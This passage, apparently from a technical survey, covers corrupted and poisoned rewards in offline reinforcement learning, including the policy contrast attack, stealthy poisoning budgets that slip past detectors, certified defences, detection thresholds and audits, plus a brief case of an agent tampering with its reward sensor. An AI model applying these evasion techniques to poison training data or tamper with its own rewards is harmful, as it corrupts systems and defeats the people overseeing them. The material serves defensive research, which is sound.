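The guarantee also fails if the attacker does not choose the smallest change. Suppose the attacker leaves A at 0.9 and raises B from 0.5 to 1.0. The margin is again 0.1, but the size of the change is 0.5 instead of 0.35. The defender would again choose each action half the time and expect at least 0.95, but would earn 0.70, which is still more than the 0.5 from always choosing B. In other cases the defence can do worse than the attacker's policy, because it maximises the guaranteed score rather than the improvement over that policy.

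The method is also harder to use on a log because Banihashem and colleagues assume that the defender has a complete table of poisoned rewards and knows the transition probabilities. A log provides only estimates of both, and small errors in these estimates break the exact ties that reveal which policies the attacker made look worse. When Banihashem and colleagues added random noise to the rewards after the attack, the defence still beat the undefended learner but lost much of its advantage. Accepting approximate ties helped with noisy rewards but could lower the score when there was no noise.

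Errors from a broken sensor are not aimed at a target policy or kept to a minimum, so the defender's set of possible true rewards may not include the actual ones.

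## Why offline learners sometimes succeed with wrong rewards

In some logs, false rewards do little damage even when every reward is wrong and the learner has no defence, such as a robust objective. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained standard offline algorithms on logs in which they had replaced the true rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards with their signs reversed. Many of the resulting policies still earned a high true reward.

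### Robots that walked on the wrong rewards

The experiments used 15 logs of simulated walking robots from D4RL, a standard collection for offline learning, and 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. Li and colleagues compared CQL, IQL, the Decision Transformer, and two algorithms with a mathematical guarantee of pessimism, ATAC and PSPI.

In the Hopper task, a one-legged robot earns a point for each step it stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Reversing the sign of the reward therefore penalises staying upright and moving forward. Yet on a log from a partly trained robot, ATAC scored 91.5 with reversed rewards and 84.8 with the true ones. With reversed rewards, its robot stayed upright for an average of 998 out of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with 457 for the robot in the log.

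The table gives average scores over ten random seeds. "Medium" logs come from a partly trained policy, "replay" logs contain everything an agent did while learning, and "medium-expert" logs mix partly trained and expert behaviour.

| Log | Behaviour cloning | Algorithm | True rewards | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
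| | | IQL | 57.4 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | ATAC | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| | | IQL | 78.4 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 53.3 |
| Hopper, replay | 26.7 | ATAC | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| | | IQL | 61.0 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | ATAC | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| | | IQL | 94.8 | 56.5 | 70.8 | 37.9 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | ATAC | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
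| | | IQL | 96.8 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 89.3 |

The effect was far from universal. On the Hopper replay log, wrong rewards lowered ATAC's score by 24 to 53 points and caused IQL to fail. CQL was even more fragile. On the Walker2d medium log, its score fell from 81.4 to 2.0 when the rewards were set to zero.

The robot-arm results were similarly mixed. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded in 82 percent of trials with true rewards and 92 percent with reversed ones, while IQL's success rate dropped from 60 to 11 percent.

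Two choices by Li and colleagues made success more likely than it would be with a real corrupted log. Before training on wrong rewards, they deleted every record in which Hopper or Walker2d fell. Otherwise a policy could have fallen over while staying within the logged data, because the algorithms treat the end of an episode as a state where the agent can stay forever. But deleting the falls requires knowing that falling is bad, which is information about the true reward. They also tuned each algorithm's pessimism separately for each log and each kind of wrong reward, using the algorithm's true score, which an analyst who doubts the rewards doesn't have.

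### How pessimism stands in for the reward

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that pessimism encourages a learner to stay within the logged data. The three-room house shows how this can produce good behaviour without a useful reward. Suppose every recorded run starts in the hallway. In half the runs, the robot goes to the kitchen and stays there. In the other half, it enters the shower and an engineer immediately stops the recording. The reward sensor has failed, so every logged reward is 0.

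Going to the kitchen and staying is then worth 0. The log contains nothing after the robot enters the shower, so a pessimistic learner assumes the worst, say a value of −20. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering the shower is worth 0.9 × (−20) = −18. The learner chooses the kitchen, which happens to be the best room. Behaviour cloning would do worse, because it would enter the shower half the time.

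Reversing the true rewards doesn't change the robot's choice. The kitchen now gives a reward of −0.9 per step, or −9 in total, which is still better than the −18 for entering the shower. But this holds only if the learner is pessimistic enough about the unknown. If it valued the unknown at −5, entering the shower would be worth −4.5, and the robot would go there.

Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the observed reward without ever leaving the states and actions in the log. Unlike imitation, this constraint rules out logged actions that lead out of the log later, such as entering the shower, which does so one step later.

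IQL can become insensitive to rewards for a different reason. If all rewards are zero and its estimates of Q and V settle at zero, every logged action gets the weight exp(0) = 1, and IQL becomes behaviour cloning. Its score of 53.1 on the Hopper medium log, against 53.3 for behaviour cloning, fits this explanation. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) shows that a related algorithm, advantage-weighted regression, also reduces to behaviour cloning when rewards are zero.

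### What the log has to look like

Staying within the log earns true reward only if the log is biased toward good behaviour, which Li and colleagues call positive data bias. Their condition requires that, for every wrong reward under consideration, any policy that stays within the log and does nearly as well as possible on the wrong reward also earns nearly the highest true reward.

The house example meets the condition because the robot can stay within the logged data only by staying in the kitchen. Suppose the log also included runs in which the robot stands in the hallway. With reversed rewards, the hallway gives −0.1 per step, or −1 in total, so the learner prefers it to the kitchen and earns a true reward of 0.1 per step instead of 0.9. The more varied data makes the learner more dependent on correct rewards. This is awkward for offline learning because wide coverage also lets a learner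 improve on the logged behavior when the rewards are correct.

The bias often comes from episode length. Hopper's episodes end when it falls, so long runs tend to be good runs, and in the medium log the score is almost proportional to the length. HalfCheetah's episodes all last 1,000 steps, however badly the robot moves, so length doesn't separate good runs from bad ones in its medium-expert log, and wrong rewards did a lot of harm there. An expert log has a different kind of bias, since nearly everything in it is worth copying.

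To estimate the bias, Li and colleagues divide the best possible score by the gap between that score and the worst result with wrong rewards. If the best score is 100, ATAC's results give an estimate of about 12 for the Hopper medium log and 1.7 for HalfCheetah medium-expert. The calculation requires true scores, so it works for benchmarks but not for logs whose true rewards are unknown.

This bias comes from the log rather than the task. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduced new logs for some of the same robot-arm tasks, recorded from agents that were still learning. On its drawer-opening log, IQL succeeded in 100 percent of trials with true rewards, 26 percent with zero rewards and none with reversed rewards. On Li and colleagues' log for the same task, the figures were 93, 84 and 52 percent. That log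 came from a scripted expert and noisy copies of it, and its successful runs ended at the goal with a marker that the learner treats as permanent success.

### What a good score says about the rewards

A policy's good performance is therefore not evidence that its rewards were correct. ATAC's Hopper policy scored 91.5 after training on a log in which essentially every reward was false. An analyst who tested for corruption by training a policy and checking how well it walked would have judged that log clean. Similarly, if removing the flagged records leaves the score unchanged, the flags may still be right, because the learner may not have been relying on those rewards.

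Final policy performance is also a weak test of a detector or a robust method when the log has a strong positive bias. Shin and colleagues replaced all rewards in 17 D4RL logs with zeros or with the log's average reward. They measured how much of the gap between the true-reward score and the lowest comparison score remained under the best uninformative alternative. Only five logs reached their threshold of 20 percent. On two maze logs, where the data show a ball travelling to many different goals, more than 86 percent of the gap remained. On four of the five Hopper logs, none of it remained.

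In the corruption experiments described earlier, Robust IQL scored 43.6 on the HalfCheetah replay log with randomly corrupted rewards. Most of that score did not require reward information, since IQL scored 36.1 on the same log in Li and colleagues' tests with every reward set to zero. The Hopper and Walker2d replay logs are harder tests because IQL scored only about 16 on each with zero rewards.

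The robot-hand logs that Xu and colleagues used come from experts. Behaviour cloning, which doesn't use rewards, averaged 69.7 on them. The Robust Decision Transformer averaged 104.1 with random rewards, but part of that lead could come from copying the experts more accurately rather than from handling false rewards better.

A control run with all rewards set to zero would help separate these explanations. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine part of evaluation, and Choi and colleagues checked their benchmark this way before using it. On each of their 11 robot-arm logs, IQL succeeded at most 26 percent of the time with any of three wrong rewards, and at least 56 percent of the time with true rewards. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports a true-reward score and a zero-reward score for every task. A sensible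 measure for work on corruption would be how much of the difference between those scores a method preserves.

### How benchmarks corrupt rewards

Most of the experiments in earlier sections corrupted some of the rewards, usually 30 percent, in one of two ways. The first replaces them with random numbers from −30 to 30. This is 30 times the standard noise scale of 1, chosen because smaller noise did little harm. Ye and colleagues used this scale in 2023, and *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) still used it. The second multiplies the rewards by a negative number, often −1. Researchers call this method adversarial, although it also picks records at random.

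Survival instinct and averaging both help explain why small noise does little harm. If the true reward for some action is r and 30 percent of its records hold random numbers centred on zero, the observed rewards average 0.7r. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so only the noise added by the corruption can do harm. With the small range, from −1 to 1, this noise has a standard deviation of about 0.3 per record, and averaging ten similar records reduces it to 0.1. With the large range, the standard deviation is about 9.5, and reaching the same accuracy takes 9,000 records.

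Reversing the sign of 30 percent of the rewards also preserves their order on average, since the average becomes 0.7r − 0.3r = 0.4r. With 30 percent corrupted, the average changes sign only if the corrupted rewards are multiplied by a number below about −2.3. Ye and colleagues' HalfCheetah test multiplied 20 percent of the rewards by −3, which left an average of 0.2r. In expectation, the right policy is therefore still optimal under these corrupted rewards, and a robust method has to recover a weakened signal from noise.

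Unlike random replacement, tampering only raises rewards and is tied to particular states. Random replacement corrupts about 30 percent of the records in every well-covered state, so thousands of shower records would still average close to their true reward of 0. The short-circuited sensor raises the reward in every shower record, so averaging doesn't remove the error.

The false values can also be less conspicuous. If genuine rewards lie between 0 and 5, a simple range check catches 92 percent of random numbers drawn from −30 to 30, but none of the shower's readings, which are within the normal range. A detector's success on the standard benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that it would find tampering. The benchmarks also don't represent an attacker who accounts for the learner's pessimism.

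The most important difference between benchmark corruption and tampering by an agent is in the logged behaviour. Experimenters corrupt benchmark rewards after collecting the data, so the log still contains the good behaviour of robots walking in pursuit of the true reward, even if all the logged rewards are wrong. An agent that tampers while making the log is pursuing the false reward, which corrupts its behaviour as well as its rewards.

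### When the protection turns into a trap

In Everitt and colleagues' 25-tile grid, the agent spent about 91 percent of its time on the corrupt tile. A pessimistic learner trained on a log of this behaviour would treat that tile as the safest place to be. The survival instinct then favours behaviour the designers don't want, and correcting the rewards may not be enough to change it. Li and colleagues warn that relabelling a log with different rewards cannot easily remove a bias in the logged behaviour, and that a learner can behave badly even with the right reward if that bias conflicts with what the user wants.

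Logs that contain little good behaviour of any kind don't protect a learner from wrong rewards either. On HalfCheetah data from an untrained policy, CQL scored 30.7 with true rewards and between −5.4 and 1.0 with wrong ones.

Deleting the tampered records can make pessimism help the designers again, because the learner then avoids the states that are missing. Li and colleagues similarly removed every record with a safety cost from 16 logs and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine logs, while the best specialised algorithm for each log did so on seven. On the four circle-driving tasks, however, ATAC's costs were roughly three to six times the limit.

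This approach works only if enough good data remains after the deletion. Suppose a log holds 10,000 shower records and one kitchen record, and an analyst has corrected every reward but deleted nothing. A learner that subtracts 1/√n from the reward of an action with n records values the shower at 0 − 0.01 = −0.01 per step and the kitchen at 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so it stays in the shower. With four kitchen records, it would value the kitchen at 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 per step and go there.

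## Rewards altered by an attacker who expects to be checked

Most benchmarks corrupt rewards at random, so a false reward can usually be compared with correct ones from similar situations. An attacker who expects a check can choose changes that leave no correct rewards from similar situations in the log.

Suppose 100 records come from the same situation. In 60 of them the agent took a good action with a true reward of 1, and in 40 it took a poor one with a true reward of 0.5. Flipping the signs of 30 percent of the rewards for each action produces changes whose absolute values add up to 48. The average rewards become 0.4 and 0.2, so the good action still looks better, and the negative values are easy to spot. With the same total change, an attacker could lower all 60 of the good action's rewards to 0.5 and raise all 40 of the poor action's to 0.95. The poor action then looks better, and every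 reward stays within the true rewards' range of 0.5 to 1.

The false rewards are consistent with one another, so residual checks, ensembles and diffusion models all miss them, as they would a constant sensor fault. The identifiability problem is the same in both cases, but here an attacker has chosen the false rewards to do harm.

### The policy contrast attack

*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) describes such an attack on learners that use neural networks. The attacker has the whole log but does not know which algorithm the victim will use. To avoid detection, the attacker changes no single reward by more than a fixed amount, because an extreme value would look suspicious, and keeps the total change within a fixed limit, because too many odd records would cast doubt on the whole log.

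Pessimistic learners stay close to the logged behaviour whatever the rewards (the survival instinct), so an attacker cannot make them learn behaviour that the log does not contain. The policy contrast attack therefore raises the rewards of logged actions that resemble the worst policy the log supports and lowers the rewards of those that resemble the best policies.

In the main experiments, both limits equalled what an attacker would need to flip the signs of a random 30 percent of rewards. Each reward could therefore move by up to twice the largest reward in the log. The table gives average scores over five runs:

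| Log and learner | True rewards | 30% flipped at random | Policy contrast attack | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert (TD3+BC) | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert (TD3+BC) | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah, replay (IQL) | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
| Walker2d, medium (CQL) | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Walker2d, replay (IQL) | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
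| Hopper, replay (CQL) | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

On five of the six logs, the attack lowered the score by an average of 20 points and random flipping by 3. On the sixth, the Hopper replay log, random flipping did slightly more harm than the attack. Random flipping is therefore a weak test of a method for a given corruption budget. Xu and colleagues did not try their attack on Robust IQL, the Robust Decision Transformer or any method that repairs the log, so these results don't show how much of those methods' advantage would survive it.

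On the HalfCheetah replay log, a simpler attack that promotes a randomly chosen policy did more damage than this one, cutting IQL's score to 1.7.

The damage also depends on the learning algorithm. On one Hopper log, the attack harmed all four algorithms tested, but AWAC, which learns by weighted imitation of the logged actions, did much better than the other three. This fits the earlier finding that weighted imitation limits the damage from false values.

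When Xu and colleagues halved the limit on how much each record's reward could change but kept the limit on the total change the same, the attack became slightly more effective, because the attacker could spread the changes over more records. Checking for large individual changes is therefore a poor defence against an attacker who can make a large total change.

They did not test any detector and base their claim of stealth only on the two limits. The published version gives the same low reward to most of the records it marks down, so in a task with continuous rewards, a simple count would reveal thousands of identical values. The general approach doesn't depend on this implementation detail. A more dependable weakness is that false rewards, even when they are consistent with one another, conflict with any reward that someone can verify outside the log.

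### Spending a small budget where it counts

Two studies from 2025 examine which records an attacker should alter. In both, the attacker changes other parts of the record, either along with the reward or instead of it, so the studies are only indirect evidence about false rewards.

*Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) caps the sum of the squared changes over the whole log and lets the size of the change vary from record to record. Qiu, Zhao and Li argue that records with large Bellman residuals have the most influence on the learned values, so they give those records the largest changes.

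The reported results cover the Walker2d robot and four learners, under seven settings that appear to trade the number of altered records against the size of each change. In the most damaging setting, CQL's total reward fell from 3,718 to 681, while random noise reduced it only to 3,152. In the mildest, it fell to 2,693. IQL lost less, dropping from 1,779 to 1,197 at worst. Most of the extra damage over random noise came from the choice of which records to alter. An attack that targets large residuals but changes each record equally brought CQL down to 929, and in one of the seven settings it did more harm than the attack that varies the size of the changes.

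Qiu and colleagues write in their abstract that the changes evade statistical and spectral defences, but they report no test of a detector. There is some reason to doubt the claim, because the attack makes its largest changes to records that already have large residuals, and a residual check might rank many of the altered records near the top. But they would be mixed with genuine records that were hard to predict, and a value function trained on the altered log might fit the changes.

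Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, find short sequences of behaviour that seldom occur in the log and slightly alter their states and actions so that they resemble common sequences. The learner then has even less evidence about situations that the log already covered poorly.

The attacker could alter up to 1 percent of the data, with each change limited to 5 percent of the largest value in the state or action. Across three simulated robots and a driving task, this cut average performance by 83 percent, or by 90 percent if the attacker could use features from a trained network. An attacker with access to only 1 percent of the log reduced CQL's reward on Walker2d by 70 percent. Behaviour cloning lost about as much as the other algorithms. It ignores rewards, so a perfect check of the rewards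 would not have prevented the damage.

Zhou and colleagues tested GradCon, a general-purpose anomaly detector, on three robot logs in which they had altered 5 percent of the records. It found about a quarter of the altered records, and 92 percent of its flags were false alarms. Its scores on clean data were nearly the same. Flagging at random would have given 95 percent false alarms, so the detector was barely better than chance. GradCon is only one method, though, and the paper does not test a detector that compares each step with its neighbours, as diffusion-based repair does. Zhou and colleagues suggest that checking whether sequences are plausible could be a defence, but leave this to future work.

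The lesson about rarity is consistent with the lower bounds for rewards described earlier, where the attacker does the most harm by altering the rarest state-action pair.

### When an attack has to be expensive

Some policies are hard to induce with false rewards even if the learner has no defence. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for this in linear decision processes, where expected rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. The result concerns online learners. The attacker watches the agent act, can change each reward before the agent receives it, and wants the agent to adopt a target policy.

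An attack counts as cheap if the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes, while the learner follows the target in all but a vanishing share of them. The test asks how large a margin m the attacker can give the target policy by choosing new rewards, subject to three conditions:

- In every state the target policy visits, the Q-value of its action exceeds that of any other action by at least m.
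- The rewards for the target policy's own actions stay as they are.
- The new rewards are still a weighted sum of the features, with weights below a fixed bound.

Standard software can solve this problem when the states and actions are finite. If the largest possible m is above zero, the attacker can make any learner whose average regret shrinks to zero adopt the target policy, with little total change to the rewards. Otherwise, at least one standard learner can withstand every attack that small.

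For example, suppose a learner chooses a drug dose of 0, 0.5 or 1, the true reward equals the dose, and the attacker wants the learner to settle on 0.5. If the learner estimates each dose's reward separately, the attacker can report a reward of 0.2 instead of 1 whenever the learner tries the full dose. The 0.5 dose then appears best by a margin of 0.3. The attacker changes the reward by 0.8 each time, but the learner tries the full dose less and less often, so the average change per round falls towards zero.

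If the learner assumes that reward is proportional to dose, the reward of the middle dose always lies halfway between the other two, so no choice of rewards can make it the best. If its reward stays at 0.5, the full dose must have a reward of 1, and the largest possible m is −0.5. The learner's assumption protects only against this target, so an attacker who wanted a dose of 0 could still succeed.

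Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues checked the predictions on linear approximations of three simulated control tasks. Retraining an approximation could change the prediction, so the same task appeared in both vulnerable and robust versions. They collected 100 environments of each kind. Where the test predicted that the attack would work, the learner adopted the target behaviour in 97 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the task. Where it predicted failure, the attack failed in 88 to 93 percent of cases, so a verdict of "robust" was wrong about one time in ten. The theorem guarantees nothing about the original tasks, which are not linear.

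The definition of a small attack on an online learner does not carry over to logs. An online attacker can stop altering rewards once the learner stops trying other actions, but the actions in a log never change. If 600 of 1,000 records show the full dose, someone editing the log has to lower the rewards in all 600 or raise the rewards for the middle dose, and a log twice as long needs twice the change. By the online definition, this is a large attack. That may offer little protection in practice, since an attacker who can alter a fixed share of the records can alter more of them in a longer log. If the log contains only six full doses, rewriting their rewards takes very little change.

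The geometric limits in the online test may also apply to logged data. For example, if a learner fits rewards proportional to dose, no edit to the log will make it rank the middle of three doses above both of the others. But the test also forbids changes to the target policy's own rewards, because an online attacker would have to make them in every episode. Someone editing a log makes them only once, so they might still be able to make the learner adopt a policy that fails the online test.

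A defender would also have to guess the attacker's target and know the true rewards and transitions. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues offer a version that estimates the task from observed data, but it may miss an attack.

### Partitioning and voting

A certified defence proves that an attacker who altered no more than a certain number of records could not have changed a particular decision. It does not try to find the altered records. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first practical certified defence for offline reinforcement learning.

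COPA divides the logged trajectories among, say, nine groups and trains a separate policy on each. In each state, the agent takes the action with the most votes from the nine policies. A trajectory's group depends only on its own contents, so altering one trajectory cannot move the others to different groups. Suppose the agent is driving a car, and seven policies vote to brake and two to drive on. If an attacker controls two of the seven, the vote can narrow to five against four and the car still brakes, but controlling three would reverse the decision. In general, an attacker cannot change the outcome by corrupting at most half as many policies as the winning margin, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties.

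Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old one may disappear from one group and the new one may appear in another. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues assigned trajectories to groups by summing the numbers in their states, so changing only a trajectory's rewards leaves it in its group and affects only one vote.

With 50 policies, plain voting and the standard algorithm DQN, the results were:

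| Task | Score of one ordinary policy | Score with voting | Average number of changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 16.8 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 2.1 |
| Highway driving | 28.9 | 29.1 | 7.2 |

Freeway is a game about crossing a road, and the right action is nearly always to go forward, so the policies tend to agree. In Breakout the paddle keeps changing direction and the votes are close. (The ordinary policy's Breakout score also varied enormously between runs.)

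These numbers are tiny compared with the size of the logs, which held 121,892 trajectories for Freeway and 209,049 for Breakout. Even a unanimous vote of 50 policies can withstand only 25 changes, however much data there is. Training more policies would raise that limit but leave each policy with less data to learn from.

Counting votes over several recent steps can help when the current vote is close. In an example from Wu and colleagues, six policies split three to three, so a single corrupted policy could change the action. Over the last seven steps, the count is 36 to 6, and reversing all seven votes of two policies still leaves a majority of 22 to 20. This method works only if the best action rarely changes. Counting over four steps lowered the Breakout score from 60.3 to 15.0 and the driving score from 29.1 to 13.4.

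Wu and colleagues state the guarantee for a policy trained on a clean log, but an analyst who has only a suspect log can also use it. If the vote on the suspect log would stay the same after any two changes, and the attacker made at most two, then the clean log would have led to the same action.

The certificate guarantees that the action would have been the same, not that it is right. In a log from the robot that settled in the shower, every group contains the shower's false rewards, so all the policies could vote to stay there. The certificate would then be as large as the method allows.

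### Noise during training

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) gets a similar guarantee from differential privacy, a technique for training on personal data without revealing any one person's record. The training program limits how far each record, or each trajectory, can move the network in one update, then adds random noise. As a result, any small set of altered records can change the probability of each possible outcome only by a limited factor.

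They train 50 policies this way and let them vote, which protects individual decisions. They also prove a lower limit on the policy's average total reward. If J is the average on the clean log, b the highest possible total and δ a small failure probability, the average after an attack is at least

e^(−L) · (J − bδ)

where L grows with the number of altered records and shrinks with more noise. With J = 80, b = 100, δ = 0.001 and L = 0.5, the guaranteed average is 48.5. Unlike COPA's guarantee on total reward, this one also covers continuous actions and environments with random outcomes.

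Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on their own Atari logs, again with DQN:

| Game | Method | Score on a clean log | Average number of altered trajectories tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No protection | 20.1 | none certified |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway | Noise level 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 |
| Freeway | Noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout | No protection | 385.4 | none certified |
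| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Noise level 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | Noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

On Freeway, noisy training tolerated several times as many altered trajectories as COPA for about the same score. On Breakout, it tolerated one more than COPA at a similar score. Tolerating more alterations lowered scores substantially, particularly with another learner, C51, whose Breakout score fell from 389.3 to 102.7 at noise level 2.

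In their headline comparison, Liu and colleagues guarantee at least half the original performance on Freeway with 7.17 percent of trajectories altered, against 0.008 percent for COPA. These percentages appear to refer to logs of very different sizes, 976 trajectories for Liu and colleagues and 121,892 for COPA. If so, the guarantees cover about 70 and 10 altered trajectories, and the improvement is sevenfold rather than nine-hundredfold. COPA's figure also covers only the first 400 steps of a game, because its search over possible outcomes becomes too large after that.

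A protected HalfCheetah policy scored 87.0 on a clean log at noise level 2, compared with 96.5 for ordinary training. Flipping every reward in 10 percent of the trajectories lowered the score to 68.5, and doing so in 20 percent lowered it to 61.0. The guaranteed minimums were 48.8 and 23.2, respectively. A cleverer attack might push the score closer to those minimums, but the tests did not include the policy contrast attack or any other targeted attack.

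How an attacker distributes the changes matters as much for certified guarantees as it does for detection. A guarantee that holds up to a limited number of altered trajectories is strongest against an attacker who rewrites a few of them completely. The policy contrast attack alters records that resemble certain behaviour. If these are scattered over most of the log, one altered reward per trajectory is enough to exceed the limit. A guarantee that counts individual records avoids this problem but covers few changes. The best average for Freeway decisions was 160 records in a log of two million, whereas altering 1 percent of that log would change 20,000.

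## Setting thresholds, auditing samples and acting on flags

Most detectors give each record a suspicion score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which to act. Researchers who corrupt a log themselves can pick the threshold that leads to the highest true reward, but an analyst with a real log has no true reward to compare against. The analyst can still estimate how often flags are wrong and check some records by hand.

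### Base rates

Suppose a log has 100,000 records, and a detector catches 90 percent of corrupted records and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. How far to trust a flag depends on how common corruption is:

| Share corrupted | Corrupted records flagged | Clean records flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 30% | 27,000 | 3,500 | 89% |

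Many benchmarks, including those Xu and colleagues used for the Robust Decision Transformer, corrupt 30 percent of the rewards. A detector that looks accurate on them may be wrong about most of the records it flags in a log where errors are rare. For 89 percent of its flags to be correct at 1 percent corruption, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.12 percent of clean records.

Flags that are right only 15 percent of the time may still be worth acting on. If keeping a corrupted record does ten times as much harm as discarding a clean one, any record with more than a one-in-eleven chance of being corrupt is worth discarding. By that rule, the analyst should act on the flags at 1 percent corruption but not at 0.1 percent. The harm usually varies between records, though. Discarding one of a robot's three recorded successes does far more harm than discarding one of its thousands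 of ordinary steps.

### Setting a threshold without clean data

One way to control false alarms is to compare each score with those of a reference set. If the set has n records, the suspect record gets a p-value of

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

The analyst flags records with p at or below a chosen level, say 1 percent. If the reference records are all clean and come independently from the same source as the clean records under test, this flags at most 1 percent of clean records on average. Steps from one episode are not independent, so the guarantee is only approximate for most logs.

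Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, studied what happens when the reference set also contains errors. Usually the test becomes too cautious. If 30 of 999 reference records are false and have the 30 highest scores, a new record must score above at least 21 of those 30 to be flagged at the 1 percent level. Only about a third of similar false records would be flagged, even though the detector scores every false record above every clean one.

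Deleting the highest-scoring reference records looks like an easy fix, but it also deletes clean records with high scores, which makes the threshold too low. Bashari and colleagues instead had the 50 highest-scoring records checked and removed only the confirmed errors. The table gives average false-alarm rates on six image datasets, with a target of 1 percent:

| Reference set | 1% contaminated | 3% contaminated | 5% contaminated |
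|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Highest scores deleted unchecked | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| 50 highest scores checked | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

At 5 percent contamination, the 50 checks increased the number of outliers detected by 79 percent, while a perfectly clean reference set increased it by 96 percent. A small clean set built from scratch with the same 50 checks detected no outliers, because a set with so few records cannot produce a p-value as low as 1 percent.

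None of these datasets was a reward log. The method also depends on false records usually scoring higher than clean ones. In the shower example, the false reward is the normal one, so false records score lower. Contamination can then raise the false-alarm rate instead of reducing it.

### Planting known errors

An analyst can estimate what share of corrupted rewards a detector catches by changing some rewards in a copy of the log, running the detector on the copy and counting how many of the changed rewards it flags. If it flags 180 of 200, its detection rate for errors of that kind is about 90 percent, give or take 4 points.

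The result gives little information about other kinds of error. Random rewards between −30 and 30 are easy to plant and find, so a useful test would also include small constant shifts, the same false reward on every record of a state, and changes to every record of a rare action. Planting only a few errors at a time is best, since a large number can change what the detector learns to treat as normal.

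Planted errors do not give the false-alarm rate, because some of the other records may already be corrupt. For that, people have to re-evaluate a random sample using evidence that the original fault could not affect. With both rates, the analyst can estimate the share of corrupted records:

(share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the 1 percent example, the detector flags 5.85 percent of records, which gives an estimated corruption rate of (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 1 percent. But if the false-alarm rate were 5.5 percent instead of 5 percent, the same flags would imply only 0.4 percent corruption. A false-alarm rate estimated from 300 clean records can easily be off by a percentage point, so a sample of that size is too small to distinguish these cases.

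### What a random audit can rule out

A random audit can also put an upper bound on the corruption rate directly. If 1 percent of rewards were false, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So if auditors check 300 randomly chosen records and find no errors, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent.

An audit of 300 records can easily miss rare corruption. If 0.1 percent of the records are corrupted, the audit has only a 26 percent chance of including even one of them. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 3,000 checks. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) reports the same difficulty with AI-generated summaries, where partial audits are least informative when nearly everything is correct and a few errors are hidden. A fixed number of errors also becomes harder to find as the log grows. If ten rewards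 are false, 300 checks have a 26 percent chance of finding at least one in a log of 10,000 records, but only a 3 percent chance in a log of 100,000.

These figures hold only if the reviewers never make mistakes. If they miss half of the false rewards they see, finding none in 300 records shows only that the rate is below about 2 percent.

Checking that a detector's scores work as probabilities, for example that 20 percent of records with a score of 20 percent are corrupt, takes even more labels. *The Verification Tax* (2026), which concerns the errors of AI models, puts the finest precision an auditor can reach at (Lε/M)^(1/3), where ε is the error rate, M the number of labels and L a constant. With L = 1, reaching a precision finer than the error rate takes more than 1/ε² labels, which is 10,000 at an error rate of 1 percent and a million at 0.1 percent. The formula applies to labels collected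 passively, and choosing which cases to label can reduce the number needed.

### Auditing rare and influential records

A small audit is much more useful when it targets the records where corruption would do the most harm. In the two-armed bandit described earlier, either the log is clean or an attacker has altered 500 of arm 1's 1,000 records. Checking ten random records from the whole log would miss that attack 60 percent of the time, while checking ten random records from arm 1 would miss it about 0.1 percent of the time.

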